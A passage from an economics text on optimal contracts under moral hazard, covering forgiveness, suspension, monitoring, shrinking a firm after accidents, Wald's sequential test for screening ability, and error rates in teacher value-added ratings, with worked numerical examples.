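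In problems where the trade-off between the parties' payoffs is a smooth curve, the waste shrinks in proportion to 1 − *δ* with or without feedback. For a principal and a risk-averse agent whose effort can vary smoothly, the result is even stronger. With very patient parties, the waste is approximately

((1 − *δ*)/*δ*) × (*ψ*′)²/*I* × |*F*″|/2

in both versions. Here *ψ*′ is the marginal cost of effort and *I* is the Fisher information, a measure of how much a result reveals about small changes in effort. *F*″ is the curvature of the principal's best possible profit as the agent's benefit changes. Better information reduces the waste, but hiding it from the agent does nothing to this leading term.

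A long review improves the evidence but requires a larger penalty at the end. A large penalty has to destroy more value than small, frequent changes in promised value, which can mostly shift value between the parties. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the gain from better evidence and the loss from the larger penalty nearly cancel. In the smooth case, a patient agent's promised value also hardly moves for a long time, so the principal has little to conceal.

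Their conclusion depends on several conditions:

- Every signal must be possible whatever the agent does, so no result can prove that he shirked.
- Extremely informative results must be rare enough, as they are with a finite set of signals or normally distributed noise.
- When more than one party has hidden conduct, the signals must help tell which of them deviated.
- The parties must be able to shift future value between them instead of only destroying it.

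Fuchs's setting and that of Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce do not meet the last condition, which is why waiting matters so much there. In the example with private evaluation, judging every period wastes 9.1 percent forever, and only delay can reduce that loss. A single long project is another exception. Sugaya and Wolitzky point to a model by Holmström and Milgrom (1987) in which the agent works for many periods but is paid and consumes only at the end. Rewards cannot be spread across later periods, and withholding feedback from the agent until the project is over can be very valuable.

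The theorem also describes how fast waste vanishes as people become more patient, but not how large it is for people of ordinary patience. In earlier work, Sugaya and Wolitzky found that secrecy can help a great deal at a fixed discount factor in some relationships, such as collusion between firms that compete in several markets.

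## Forgiveness, suspension and other substitutes for firing

When a run of bad luck brings an agent to the firing threshold, the principal often has good reason to keep him. She knows that he worked, and if she fires him and nobody can replace him, she loses everything he would have produced. But an agent who expects her to keep him anyway has less reason to work.

In the version of the running example where a bad result costs the principal 25, an agent who works earns her 6.5 per period before pay. Suppose she can't replace him. After each bad result, she forgives him with a fixed probability and otherwise fires him. After each good result, she pays the smallest bonus that keeps him working.

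| Chance of forgiveness | Bonus needed | Average time in the job | Value of the job to the agent | Principal's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10 periods | 3.5 | 34 |
| 50% | 1.83 | 20 periods | 6.7 | 50 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 100 periods | 24 | 68 |
| 100% | 5 | Forever | 70 | 40 |

The principal doubles her profit by forgiving nine bad results in ten instead of firing the agent after the first one. She pays larger bonuses but keeps a useful agent ten times as long.

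Eventually, though, he loses the lottery. If she fires him, both get nothing more. If she ignores the lottery and keeps him, she can expect another 68 and he can expect 24. An agent who expects this will treat a 90 percent chance of forgiveness as a certainty. A bad result then costs him only the bonus of 2.71, but he must stand to lose 5 for working to be worthwhile, so he shirks. The principal has to raise the bonus to 5, and her profit falls to 40. Being able to carry out the threat, even when both would by then prefer to drop it, is therefore worth 28 to her.

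The threat to fire is easier to believe when replacing the agent is cheap. If the principal can hire someone else for free, she can fire at the first bad result and make about 5 per period whoever holds the job, so she gains nothing by keeping the old agent. When DeMarzo and Sannikov let the investors replace the agent, the most the investors can gain by forgiving him is the cost of replacing him.

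### A threat that survives renegotiation

In DeMarzo and Sannikov's 2004 example, the investors would not forgive the agent. Liquidating the firm gives them 65, which is more than their claim is worth at any promised value above zero. They would prefer forgiveness if the liquidation value were below about 56.

Suppose liquidation would pay the investors 40. The model's equations then give a credit line of about 76. Once the firm has used it up, the investors can liquidate and take 40, or they can keep the agent on with a new promised value of about 12 and hold a claim worth 43. Both sides prefer to keep the agent on, so the threat of liquidation isn't credible.

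A contract is renegotiation-proof if the two sides never reach a point where both would gain by rewriting it. To meet this condition, DeMarzo and Sannikov raise the lower bound on the agent's promised value from the outside option, *R*, to *R*\*, the level at which the investors' profit curve is flat. This keeps the promised value out of the range where profit rises with it. In this example *R* is zero and *R*\* is about 14.

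When the agent's promised value reaches 14, the investors draw lots. Either they close the firm, which takes him to zero, or they let him continue with a very slightly higher promised value. The chance of closure is that small increase divided by 14, so on average he still gets what they promised him. If *P* is the sum of all the increases so far, the firm is still running with probability

exp(−*P*/(*R*\* − *R*)).

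Half of all such firms have closed by the time the increases add up to 10.

Neither side can improve on the lottery after the draw. The investors' claim at the lower bound is worth 40, the same as liquidation, so they don't mind closing the firm. The agent would prefer to continue, but promising him more would reduce the investors' profit.

This credibility reduces the credit line from 76 to about 60, which leaves the agent less room for bad luck. It also means that investors can never expect to make more than the liquidation value, so they will fund a project only if liquidating its assets would cover their outlay. Investors would be willing to put 42 into this firm if they could commit to closing it, but would refuse without that commitment.

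DeMarzo and Sannikov note that the lower bound is the same as for an agent who could quit and start a new firm immediately. Forgiveness that is certain weakens the threat of termination as much as an immediate second chance elsewhere does.

### Suspension without pay

A principal can also punish an agent by suspending him for a while, during which he does no work and gets no pay. She still owes him his promised value, which grows with interest, and he comes back when it is high enough to give him an incentive to work again.

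In the earlier example, an agent hired at a promised value of 3.5 was down to 1.86 after one good result and one bad one, and the principal drew lots to decide whether to keep him. If she suspends him instead, he keeps his job and his promised value grows back to 3.5 in about 12 periods.

In Sannikov's model, the principal fires the agent when the agent's promised value falls to his outside option. Grochulski and Zhang ask when she would do better to suspend him. During a suspension, his promised value grows with interest until he can return to work. This requires a positive outside option, because a promised value of zero earns no interest and the suspension would never end.

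The next table applies this to the running example, where a bad result again costs 25 and the agent's promised value has just fallen to his outside option. He will work again once his promised value reaches 3.5 plus the discounted value of that option. An agent who works forever produces 110 after the cost of effort, so the principal can make at most 110 minus what she owes him when he returns. The last column shows this maximum discounted to the start of the suspension.

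| Agent's outside option | Suspension needed | Most she can make after his return | Worth at the start of the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never ends | – | 0 |
| 1 | 30 periods | 105 | 23 |
| 10 | 6 periods | 96 | 71 |
| 30 | 2 periods | 77 | 69 |
| 60 | 1 period | 47 | 44 |

These are upper limits, because the agent may have more bad luck later, but they show why suspension suits a moderate outside option. An agent with a poor outside option needs a very long suspension, while one with a good outside option returns quickly but is so expensive to keep that the principal earns little profit after he returns. If firing an agent were worth 50 to the principal, she would fire those in the first, second and last rows and might suspend the other two.

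She also needs a poor alternative of her own, since waiting for him means going without it. Grochulski and Zhang reduce the choice to a simple test. Let *F* be her profit under a contract that fires the agent at his outside option *B*, and let *L* be what she gets by firing him. A short suspension raises his promised value in proportion to *B*, which raises her profit in proportion to *F*′(*B*)*B*. Meanwhile she loses interest on *L*. Suspension is therefore better when

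*F*′(*B*)*B* ≥ *L*.

If *L* is zero, she should suspend him whenever *B* is positive and the relationship is profitable.

Oddly, a better outside option can make an agent less likely to lose his job, because it shortens the suspension enough to make suspending him worthwhile. Once suspension replaces firing, the agent leaves only when he has done so well that the principal retires him. A slight difference in either side's outside option can cause this switch, so two similar jobs can have very different average lengths.

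Grochulski and Zhang predict that suspensions should be common in mid-level skilled jobs. Firms can easily replace workers in low-level jobs, and people in top jobs have good alternatives, so both groups should face dismissal instead. They leave this prediction for others to test.

Suspension in their sense can mean staying at home, but it can also be any task that the agent can't shirk and the principal can underpay him for. They mention a professor who gets a heavy teaching load after a spell of little research. Even tedious busywork that produces nothing can be better than idleness, because the principal owes the agent compensation for doing it, and his promised value recovers faster if she withholds that compensation.

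Zhu (2013), in *Optimal Contracts with Shirking*, had already found suspensions in a different setting, a version of DeMarzo and Sannikov's firm in which the principal may prefer to let the agent shirk at times. Zhu holds the outside options fixed and varies how much the agent enjoys shirking and how much damage it does. If shirking does great damage, the principal never allows it and fires the agent instead. If it does little damage and he enjoys it a lot, she lets him shirk as a reward for success. If he enjoys it only a little, she can punish him with a period of low effort without pay.

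Zhu's principal uses suspension because she is more patient than the agent. To an agent with a promised value of 1.86, a 12-period wait for a job worth 3.5 is as good as a 53 percent chance of having it now. If the principal is equally patient and has no other use for the post, the two are equally good for her as well. But if her discount factor is 0.98 per period and the agent's is 0.95, waiting preserves 78 percent of the value to her of his return, while the lottery preserves only 53 percent. Zhu calls this "saving-the-best-for-last".

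Relative patience also affects when the principal suspends the agent. In Zhu's model, the principal typically suspends the agent while the contract is still worth more to him than his outside option. In Grochulski and Zhang's model, where the principal and agent are equally patient, the principal never suspends the agent before the contract's value to him falls to that of his outside option.

Suspension avoids the problem with plain forgiveness because the agent has to wait for his pay in return for a second chance. Zhu calls this "buying" the principal's forgiveness in an earlier version of the paper, *Sticky Incentives and Dynamic Agency* (Zhu, 2011). The agent knows in advance that she will take him back, but he also knows that another bad result will bring the suspension closer.

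### Checking what the agent does

The principal could also look at the agent's conduct instead of relying on results. Suppose she has some chance of catching him in each period he shirks, and never accuses him when he works. An agent with 10 to lose will then work if that chance is 10 percent, because his expected loss from shirking is 1, the same as what he saves. She no longer has to punish bad results. If the chance is 5 percent, checks provide half the incentive, and the penalty for a bad result can fall from 5 to 2.5.

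Piskorski and Westerfield (2016) added checks of this kind to DeMarzo and Sannikov's model. As Grochulski and Zhang explain, the principal normally combines checks with incentives based on results. When the agent's promised value gets very low, she can increase the checks until that value no longer depends on results, so bad luck can't lower it further.

Once the agent's promised value has fallen to his outside option, he loses nothing from ordinary dismissal, so the checks can deter shirking only through the stigma described earlier. If the stigma lowers his payoff by 4, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to make him work. If it lowers his payoff by only 0.5, even certain detection won't make him work, and the principal has to end the relationship despite the checks.

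Real checks are sometimes wrong, and the earlier formula for the harm from false dismissal also applies to them. If a check catches 10 percent of shirkers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of agents who worked, the likelihood ratio is 100. The average loss from wrongful firing for an agent who works is then about 0.01 per period, compared with 0.5 in the running example.

*Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2023) studies how good evidence about an agent's effort should be when better evidence costs more. The principal can buy any kind of evidence except perfect proof, which would be infinitely expensive. The wage is fixed, and she can commit to a plan for monitoring the agent and deciding whether to keep him.

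The principal's best plan is to wait for rare pieces of bad news and fire the agent as soon as one arrives, even though she is free to build up a detailed file on him. She does better to combine weak evidence until it is strong enough to justify firing him than to report each piece separately. While he keeps his job, the only part of his past that matters is how long he has been there, whereas every result matters in the contracts based on promised value.

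As time passes without bad news, the principal demands stronger evidence and fires less often. The agent's promised value rises the longer he stays, so he has more to lose. In the running example, when the agent has about 10 to lose and the likelihood ratio is 3, he must face a 5 percent chance of dismissal each period. When he has 18 to lose and the ratio is 50, about 0.1 percent is enough. In Wong's model the chance falls so fast that some agents are never fired, although the principal never stops monitoring them.

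When an agent has more to lose, his future depends more on whether bad news arrives. He therefore learns more about where he stands, and the principal has to deter more elaborate plans for shirking. She can spend more on monitoring to get better evidence, and Wong shows that she should do so until the extra cost equals the loss from exposing him to that information. Her spending on monitoring eventually rises with his time in the job, even though she almost never fires him.

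This pattern fits a finding by Mincer and Jovanovic (1981), which Wong cites, that workers become less likely to leave a job the longer they have held it. The finding is weak support for the theory because learning about ability could also produce it.

Patience helps less here than with Radner's reviews. If both sides become twice as patient, the principal saves on evidence by running the whole monitoring plan at half speed, and both sides' average payoffs stay the same.

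The principal may need commitment to keep an agent as well as to fire him. If monitoring is expensive, the precise evidence needed for a long-serving agent can cost more than he brings in. The principal would then want to dismiss him even without bad news, so her earlier promise of a secure job would be worth little unless she were bound by it.

### Shrinking the job after an accident

*Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) models firms that face rare, expensive accidents. One of its examples is the 2005 explosion at a BP refinery in Texas, after which an outside panel faulted the company's leadership on safety. The damage from such an accident can far exceed what the firm's managers own, so nobody can make them pay for all of it.

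In the model, the firm earns a steady profit proportional to its size. Accidents follow a Poisson process, so the chance of one doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. Care lowers the rate but doesn't reduce it to zero. The principal, who could be an investor, an insurer or the public, bears the damage. The manager saves himself trouble by being careless, and he saves more in a larger firm.

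Suppose a firm of size 1 has 0.1 accidents per period with care and 0.3 without, and carelessness saves the manager 1 per period. Each accident must then reduce his promised value by 5 per unit of size, the same penalty as for a bad result in the running example. Like the deductible in Holmström's burglary example, the penalty doesn't depend on how much damage the accident did.

After an accident, the agent's remaining promised value must be enough to cover the penalty for another one. If it isn't, the principal shrinks the firm until it is. In a firm half the size, the agent gains half as much from carelessness, so half the penalty is enough to deter him.

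| Event | Promised value | Size of the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 1 |
| First accident | 7 | 1 |
| Second accident, immediately afterward | 2 | 0.4 |
| Four periods without an accident | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Third accident | 1.3 | 0.27 |

The manager loses 5 after the first accident, but the firm stays intact because he has 7 left, enough to cover another penalty. The second accident leaves him with 2, which covers the penalty only for a firm of size 0.4 or smaller. Shrinking the firm destroys profitable capacity, so in Biais and colleagues' model the principal does it only after an accident, and only as much as necessary.

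In DeMarzo and Sannikov's firm, losses are small and continuous, so anyone can see liquidation approaching as the credit line runs out. When losses come from accidents, each one takes a large amount at once, and nobody can predict when the firm will shrink. But each accident leads to only a partial cut in the firm's size, so repeated accidents shrink the firm without closing it.

The firm's growth also depends on the manager's record. The firm can grow only at a limited rate, since new plants take time to build and new staff to train. A larger firm increases the temptation to be careless, so the principal lets it expand only once the manager has gone long enough without an accident to have plenty to lose. If the good record continues, she starts to pay him. She puts growth before pay because growth creates value that both can share. She stops his pay after an accident and stops the growth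 after further accidents.

The firm survives in the long run only if its growth between accidents outweighs the average proportional cut after them. It can grow without limit if growth is cheap and fast and accidents are infrequent, but its size eventually shrinks toward zero if growth is slow or expensive. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's model, by contrast, every firm eventually closes.

Ordinary insurance can produce the same arrangement. In *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008), the firm holds cash reserves equal to the manager's promised value. After an accident, it pays a deductible of 5 per unit of size from these reserves, and the insurer covers the rest. If the remaining cash couldn't cover another deductible, the policy requires the firm to shrink. The slides also suggest using the model to limit how much traders at an investment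 bank may put at risk. Restrictions on an AI system after an incident would have a similar form.

### The same bad luck under each arrangement

We return to the agent with a promised value of 1.86 and assume that both sides discount by 0.95, that nobody can replace him, and that his job can shrink in proportion.

| What she does | Chance that he loses his job now | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
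| Draws lots | 47% | All his future work, if she fires him |
| Suspends him | 0 | About 12 periods of work |
| Cuts his job to 53% | 0 | 47% of his work until the job can grow again |
| Checks his conduct | 0 | Checks that catch a shirker 35% of the time now and 25% next period |

The first three are worth the same to her on average, because a 53 percent chance of keeping him, a delay that reduces the value of his work to 53 percent, and a job cut to 53 percent of its size all preserve the same share of her profit. The agent is no worse off either. Under these assumptions, she can therefore avoid the false dismissal without lowering her average profit.

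These assumptions are strong. If the principal can hire a replacement, the lottery becomes more attractive, because firing the agent opens the post. Many jobs can't shrink to 53 percent, and a firm that closes part of a plant may not be able to reopen it when the manager's record improves.

Suspension and smaller jobs also leave the penalty for bad luck unchanged. A bad result must still cost the agent 5 in today's money, and an agent who works still has a bad result in one of every ten periods. He may lose months of pay or half his responsibilities instead of his job, but the loss is still undeserved. Checks do reduce this loss, because they let the principal rely less on noisy results. In the example, she can ignore his results for two periods while his promised value rises from 1.86 to 4.2, then start judging him by results again.

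The substitutes don't remove the commitment problem. Once a suspension has begun, both sides may want to end it early, and shrinking a profitable firm after an accident looks just as wasteful as closing one. Biais and colleagues assume the principal can commit fully. Grochulski and Zhang find that when firing the agent is worth nothing to the principal, a suspension can survive renegotiation if she begins it early enough, at the point where cutting it short would bring her no profit. If firing him is worth something, the renegotiation-proof contract goes back to random dismissal.

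The principal's commitment to fire is easier to keep when her check on agents' effort is accurate. Agents work when they expect such a check, and if it never flags an agent who worked, she never has to decide whether to forgive one.

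## Firing to remove the less able

So far all agents have been equally able, so a principal could not get a more able agent by firing the current one. Suppose instead that an able agent gets a bad result in one period out of ten and a poor agent in three out of ten, however hard either works, and that nobody knows which kind a new agent is. Earlier, these were the probabilities of a bad result for an agent who worked and one who shirked. Now a bad result makes it more likely that the agent is a poor one, and therefore that he will get a bad result next period.

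To decide whether to replace him, the principal needs to track the probability that he is poor. Bayes' rule tells her how:

new odds that he is poor = old odds × likelihood ratio of the result.

Each result multiplies the odds that the agent is poor rather than able by its likelihood ratio, which is 3 for a bad result and 0.78 for a good one.

### Two thresholds on the same record

An incentive threshold is a level of promised value, and it applies even when the principal is certain that the agent worked. A selection threshold is a probability that the agent is poor. The table shows the promised value and the probability that the agent is poor for some records from the earlier example, for an agent who starts with a promised value of 10 and comes from a pool in which one agent in ten is poor.

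| Results so far | Promised value | Probability that he is poor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10% |
| Bad, bad | 3.5 | 50% |
| Bad, bad, bad | 0.02 | 75% |
| Four good | 19.1 | 4% |
| Four good, then three bad | 10.6 | 52% |
| Four good, then six bad | 0.8 | 97% |

After four good results and three bad ones, the agent's promised value under the incentive contract is slightly higher than it was on his first day. But he is now more likely to be poor than able, so a principal who cared only about ability might well replace him. Conversely, an agent hired at a promised value of 3.5 loses his job under the incentive contract at the first bad result, when such a principal would keep him because there is still a 75 percent chance that he is able.

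One reason is that results affect the two numbers differently. Ignoring interest, the promised value recovers from a bad result after three good ones, but the principal's estimate of the probability that the agent is able takes five. The order of results affects the promised value but not the probability, if ability never changes.

The principal also doesn't need to commit to a selection threshold, because she will want to fire the agent once she thinks he probably has low ability.

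The principal should set the threshold according to what a replacement costs. If hiring is free, she should fire anyone who is more likely than a newcomer to be poor. Under this rule, a new agent loses his job if his first result is bad, and he needs five good results in a row before he can survive a bad one. Every record that ends in dismissal is at most three times as likely from a poor agent as from an able one. Since all poor agents eventually lose their jobs, at least a third of able agents must lose theirs too. The principal still gains from each dismissal, because the replacement has better prospects and costs her nothing.

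### Wald's sequential test

When replacing people is expensive, or the principal cares about treating able agents fairly, she will want stronger evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a method for collecting it during the Second World War, when the practical problem was inspecting batches of military supplies without testing more items than necessary. His sequential test works with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying. If the principal will accept a 5 percent chance of each error, she proceeds as follows:

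1. Start the agent's score at 0.
2. Add 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) after a bad result, and subtract 0.25 after a good one.
3. Fire him if the score reaches 2.94.
4. Confirm him in the job if it falls to −2.94.
5. Otherwise, wait for another result.

Three bad results at the start take the score to 3.30, and she fires him. Twelve good results at the start take it to about −3.02, and she confirms him.

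The limit of 2.94 is the logarithm of 19, which is 0.95/0.05. Any record that takes the score that high is at least 19 times as likely to come from a poor agent as from an able one. Adding up all such records, the test must fire poor agents at least 19 times as often as able ones. If it fires 95 percent of poor agents, it can fire at most 5 percent of able agents. The same argument gives the lower limit. In general, if the principal accepts a probability *α* of firing an able agent and *β* of keeping a poor one, the limits are

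ln((1 − *β*)/*α*) and ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)).

To find how long a decision takes, divide the distance the score has to travel by its average movement per period. For a poor agent the average movement is

0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.154.

A less able agent's score ends at 2.94 in 95 percent of cases and at −2.94 in the rest, so its average final value is 2.65. The score rises by 0.154 per period on average, so the test takes about 2.65/0.154, or 17 periods. An able agent's score falls by 0.116 per period on average, so testing him takes about 23 periods.

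These figures ignore overshoot. A bad result usually pushes the score past 2.94 rather than exactly to it, so real decisions take somewhat longer.

A test of fixed length would need 41 periods to get both error rates below 5 percent, with dismissal at eight or more bad results. Wald's test takes about half as long on average because it stops as soon as the results are clear enough. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates has a shorter average length for either kind of agent.

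The test assumes that ability is fixed and that agents don't need incentives to work. A confirmed agent can't lose his job afterward, so the kind of agent described in earlier sections would have a reason to shirk.

### What certainty would cost

The principal can make errors rarer by moving the limits further apart, at a price in time:

| Each error rate | Periods to decide, poor agent | Periods to decide, able agent |
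|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 23 |
| 1% | 29 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 45 | 59 |
| 0.01% | 60 | 79 |

Each tenfold reduction in both errors adds about 15 periods for a poor agent and 20 for an able one. Because either kind of agent can produce any record, zero error would require infinite limits, which no score would ever reach.

Each period spent waiting to replace a poor agent with an able one reduces output by 2. With a discount factor of 0.95, an improvement that starts after 45 periods is worth only a tenth of the same improvement today. The test also takes much longer when agents are more alike. If a poor agent had bad results 20 percent of the time instead of 30, deciding at the 5 percent level would take about 60 periods for a poor agent and 72 for an able one.

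As with workers and shirkers, the share of able agents among those fired depends on how many poor agents were in the pool to begin with:

| Poor agents in the pool | Able agents among those fired | Poor agents among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 84% | 0.05% |

If a careful employer hires well, most of the agents she fires for poor results will therefore be capable. When only one agent in ten is poor, she needs a likelihood ratio of 171 to be 95 percent sure that an agent is poor, compared with 19 when half are. For a new agent, reaching 171 takes five bad results in a row.

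Regularly firing weak performers can work well in the first round and do mostly harm in the second. Suppose she starts with 10 percent poor agents, applies the test, and then applies it again to the survivors using fresh results. Only 0.6 percent of the survivors are poor, so nine in ten of the agents she fires the second time are able.

### When effort and ability are both hidden

In most jobs the principal is unsure about both. Much of the theory comes from the study of elections, where voters can do little to an officeholder except replace him. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, contrasts selecting good types with sanctioning poor performance. The two can conflict because a voter who looks ahead will choose whichever candidate she expects to do better, which may mean forgiving an incumbent she had meant to punish.

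*Optimal Retention in Agency Problems* (Banks and Sundaram, 1998) studies a principal who faces a series of agents and whose only tool is deciding whom to keep. She can't commit in advance, so she keeps an agent only if she wants to when she makes the decision. The paper shows that, under general conditions, some equilibria have two features: she keeps an agent only if his results exceed a cut-off, and better agents behave better.

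If agents can serve at most two terms, an agent in his second term has nothing left to work for. When all agents are identical, the principal would therefore always prefer a newcomer, who might still be trying. But if she never keeps anyone, newcomers have no reason to try either. When agents differ in ability, a good first term suggests that the agent is able, which gives her a reason to keep him and gives newcomers a reason to try. Banks and Sundaram find that an agent of any given type is more productive when the principal is unsure of types than when everyone is known to be of that type.

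In Banks and Sundaram's model, retained agents slacken and their output always falls over time, yet they do better on average than untried agents because the principal has fired the less able ones. A decline after reappointment therefore needn't mean that she chose badly. Banks and Sundaram also show that adding uncertainty about agents' ability can't benefit her overall, except in cases they consider uninteresting.

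In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) study what happens in the long run without term limits. Some politicians are good types who always work, and the rest are opportunists who like office and dislike effort. Each voter cares only about the current period, and no result proves that a politician shirked.

If the disutility of effort is low, results are informative and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. In the running example, replacing an incumbent at his first bad result achieves this as long as an opportunist's disutility of effort is at most about 57 percent of the value he places on a period in office. Voters are willing to replace him because they expect an opportunist who survived a bad result to stop working. But they never learn which politicians are good, because opportunists who always work produce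 the same records.

The same favorable conditions also allow worse equilibria, in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. Voters in these equilibria sometimes replace an incumbent who is more likely than a newcomer to be a good type, because they expect an opportunist with his reputation to work less hard than a new one. Under a pure selection threshold, voters would keep this incumbent.

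When conditions are too poor to keep opportunists working, the long-run outcome is oddly better. Opportunists shirk often enough for voters to identify them from their records and eventually replace them all. A good politician then takes office and stays permanently. Kartik and colleagues prove that every equilibrium ends in permanent effort exactly when no equilibrium has effort from the start. Voters who live through the years of sorting get little benefit from this eventual outcome.

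Real elections seem both to motivate politicians and to remove the less able. *Electoral Accountability and Control in US Cities* fits a model with hidden effort and hidden types to mayoral elections in large cities with two-term limits. Mayors of different types perform very differently, but effort accounts for more of the total effect of elections than selection does.

All of this assumes that agents can't alter the noise in their results. In *Too Good To Be True?*, Espinosa and Ray (2022) let an agent who knows his own type do so, perhaps at a cost. The principal then distrusts extreme results, good or bad, and keeps the agent only if his result falls in a middle range. A fund manager with a spectacular year may have taken a reckless gamble, so keeping everyone above a simple cut-off would retain some people who should be removed.

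### Firms that grow more lenient

A manager's ability may also change. One who suited a firm well can suit it badly after a new technology arrives, and he will often notice before the board does. Garrett and Pavan (2012) model this in *Managerial Turnover in a Changing World*. The firm's cash flow in each period is the sum of the manager's current productivity, his effort and noise, and the board sees only the total. The board can commit to a contract that sets pay, effort and the conditions for keeping him.

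In this model, the board uses pay to motivate the manager and dismissal to select who holds the job. It decides whether to fire him based on the productivity he reports and ignores cash flow, because a manager can always adjust his effort to match another manager's cash flow. Garrett and Pavan note that this separation between the roles of pay and dismissal might not hold under limited liability.

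A very productive manager can pretend to be mediocre and deliver mediocre results with less effort. The firm has to pay him enough that he doesn't. It can pay him less if mediocre managers get a worse deal, so it gives them weaker incentives and commits to firing them sooner. These measures work best in the early years, because productivity drifts and a manager's initial advantage wears off. A threat to fire mediocre managers in year fifteen does little to deter a productive manager from pretending, since he doesn't know how productive he will be by then.

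The firm therefore demands less productivity from a manager the longer he stays. When he loses his job, his productivity must be at its lowest point since he arrived. A board acting entirely for the shareholders would choose this policy, though outsiders may conclude that the manager had become too well connected to remove.

Garrett and Pavan compare this with the efficient policy, which maximizes the combined gains of the firm and all its managers and keeps the same standard forever. The firm either keeps too many managers at every stage, or fires too many early and too few later. Their two-period example shows what decides between these. First-period productivity is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and a fraction *γ* of it carries over to the second period, along with a fresh shock. Efficiency requires replacing the bottom half after the first period. Working through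 their equations gives the firm's choice:

| Share of productivity that carries over (*γ*) | Managers the firm fires |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.24 | None |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.845 | 50% |
| 1 | 53% |

In a long relationship, tenure plays the role of *γ*. A manager's starting productivity is a good predictor of his productivity in his second year but tells the firm almost nothing about his twentieth, so the firm may be too strict at first but always becomes too lenient. A newcomer knows his own productivity when he signs, and the firm has to pay him for that knowledge. The payment is a cost to the firm but not a loss to society, because the newcomer receives it, so the firm keeps the incumbent too long. Garrett and Pavan suggest that a mandatory retirement age, or a temporary tax break after a change of management, could in principle help.

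Their prediction is hard to test because it concerns managers of equal productivity, and the average dismissal rate could rise or fall with tenure as the mix of managers changes. Falling dismissal rates would also fit simple learning about ability, or a contract designed only to motivate. For example, in *Optimal Political Career Dynamics*, which is mainly about hidden effort, first-term politicians are among the most likely to lose office, and politicians tend to become more secure and work less the longer they stay.

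### Rating teachers by their pupils' progress

School systems have tried to judge ability from results on a large scale, using value-added models, which estimate a teacher's contribution from how much her pupils' test scores rise. In *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, Schochet and Chiang (2013) calculated how often such ratings would be wrong. They treated a rating as a statistical test, derived formulas for its errors under two common estimation methods, and applied the formulas to teachers in the upper elementary grades.

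Schochet and Chiang put the error rate for comparing a teacher with the average at about 35 percent with one year of data and about 25 percent with three. Flipping a coin would be wrong half the time, so the two extra years bring a fairly modest improvement. Their overall rates are lower, at 10 percent for false positives and 20 percent for false negatives, presumably because many teachers are far enough from the dividing line to be easy to classify.

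The drop from 35 to 25 percent is almost exactly what one would expect if yearly noise averages out and a teacher's quality stays the same. On those assumptions, ten years of data would reduce the error rate to about 11 percent, and reaching 5 percent would take about 18 years. Company boards also learn slowly. Lyman, in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, estimates that boards still have about 40 percent of their initial uncertainty about a chief executive's quality after 15 years.

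The share of firings that are mistaken also depends on how many bad teachers there are. Suppose that one teacher in ten is bad enough to deserve dismissal, and that a district fires everyone its ratings flag. If the ratings wrongly flag 10 percent of adequate teachers and miss 20 percent of bad ones, slightly more than half of the fired teachers will have been adequate. If both error rates are 25 percent, three quarters will have been. The district might still raise the average quality of its teachers, if it can find replacements as good as the typical recruit and the disruption doesn't outweigh the improvement.

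## Separating bad luck from bad conduct: executives and coaches

It takes years of further results to find out whether someone was unlucky, but a principal can also look for other evidence about why a result was bad. Holmstrom's 1979 paper gives the standard rule for choosing that evidence, now called the informativeness principle. A contract should use every signal that adds to what the results already reveal about the agent's effort, and ignore the rest.

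Let *x* be the result and *y* some other signal. The principal can safely ignore *y* if the likelihood ratio

P(*x*, *y* | shirk) / P(*x*, *y* | work)

depends only on *x*. If it also varies with *y*, the same result is stronger evidence of shirking in some cases than in others, and she can generally do better by treating those cases differently.

The flat deductible for burglaries, described earlier, follows from the second half of the principle because the amount stolen is pure noise. Boards can violate the same half by giving too much weight to round numbers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) points out that stock returns of 0.1 percent and −0.1 percent are almost identical evidence, so a board that is much more likely to fire a chief executive after the negative return violates the principle.

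### Subtracting the industry average

Suppose the agent runs one of many similar firms. The firm normally earns 10 per period. It earns 10 less if it runs into trouble of its own, which happens with probability 1/19 if the agent works and 5/19 if he shirks. In one period out of twenty, a slump also lowers every firm's earnings by 10.

A principal who checks only whether profit fell below 10 is back in the running example, where a bad result has probability 0.1 with effort and 0.3 without. Half of a working agent's bad results now come in slumps. She can remove the effect of the slump by subtracting the industry's average profit, assuming that the other agents work:

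| What happened | Profit | Industry average | Difference | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Trouble at this firm | 0 | 9.5 | −9.5 | 5 |
| Slump only | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Slump and trouble at this firm | −10 | −0.5 | −9.5 | 5 |

A profit of 0 is fairly strong evidence of shirking in a normal period and slight evidence of effort in a slump. The agent can't affect the industry average, so on its own it is no evidence about his effort. But the principal can use it to tell which bad profits a slump could explain.

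Under the earlier contract with a wage of 2, the principal fired a working agent in 5.3 percent of periods. If she judges him by the difference between his result and the industry's, and the job is still worth 10 to him, she needs to fire him after only half of the periods in which he does worse than the industry. She then fires a working agent in 2.6 percent of periods, and over five periods she fires 12 percent of working agents instead of 24 percent. The wage falls to 1.75 because she no longer has to compensate him for the risk of a slump.

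A principal who fires only to remove less able agents should make the same adjustment, because an industry-wide slump isn't evidence about ability either. Firms differ in how much they move with their industry, so she should subtract only the part of the industry's movement that the firm usually shares.

### Chief executives in a downturn

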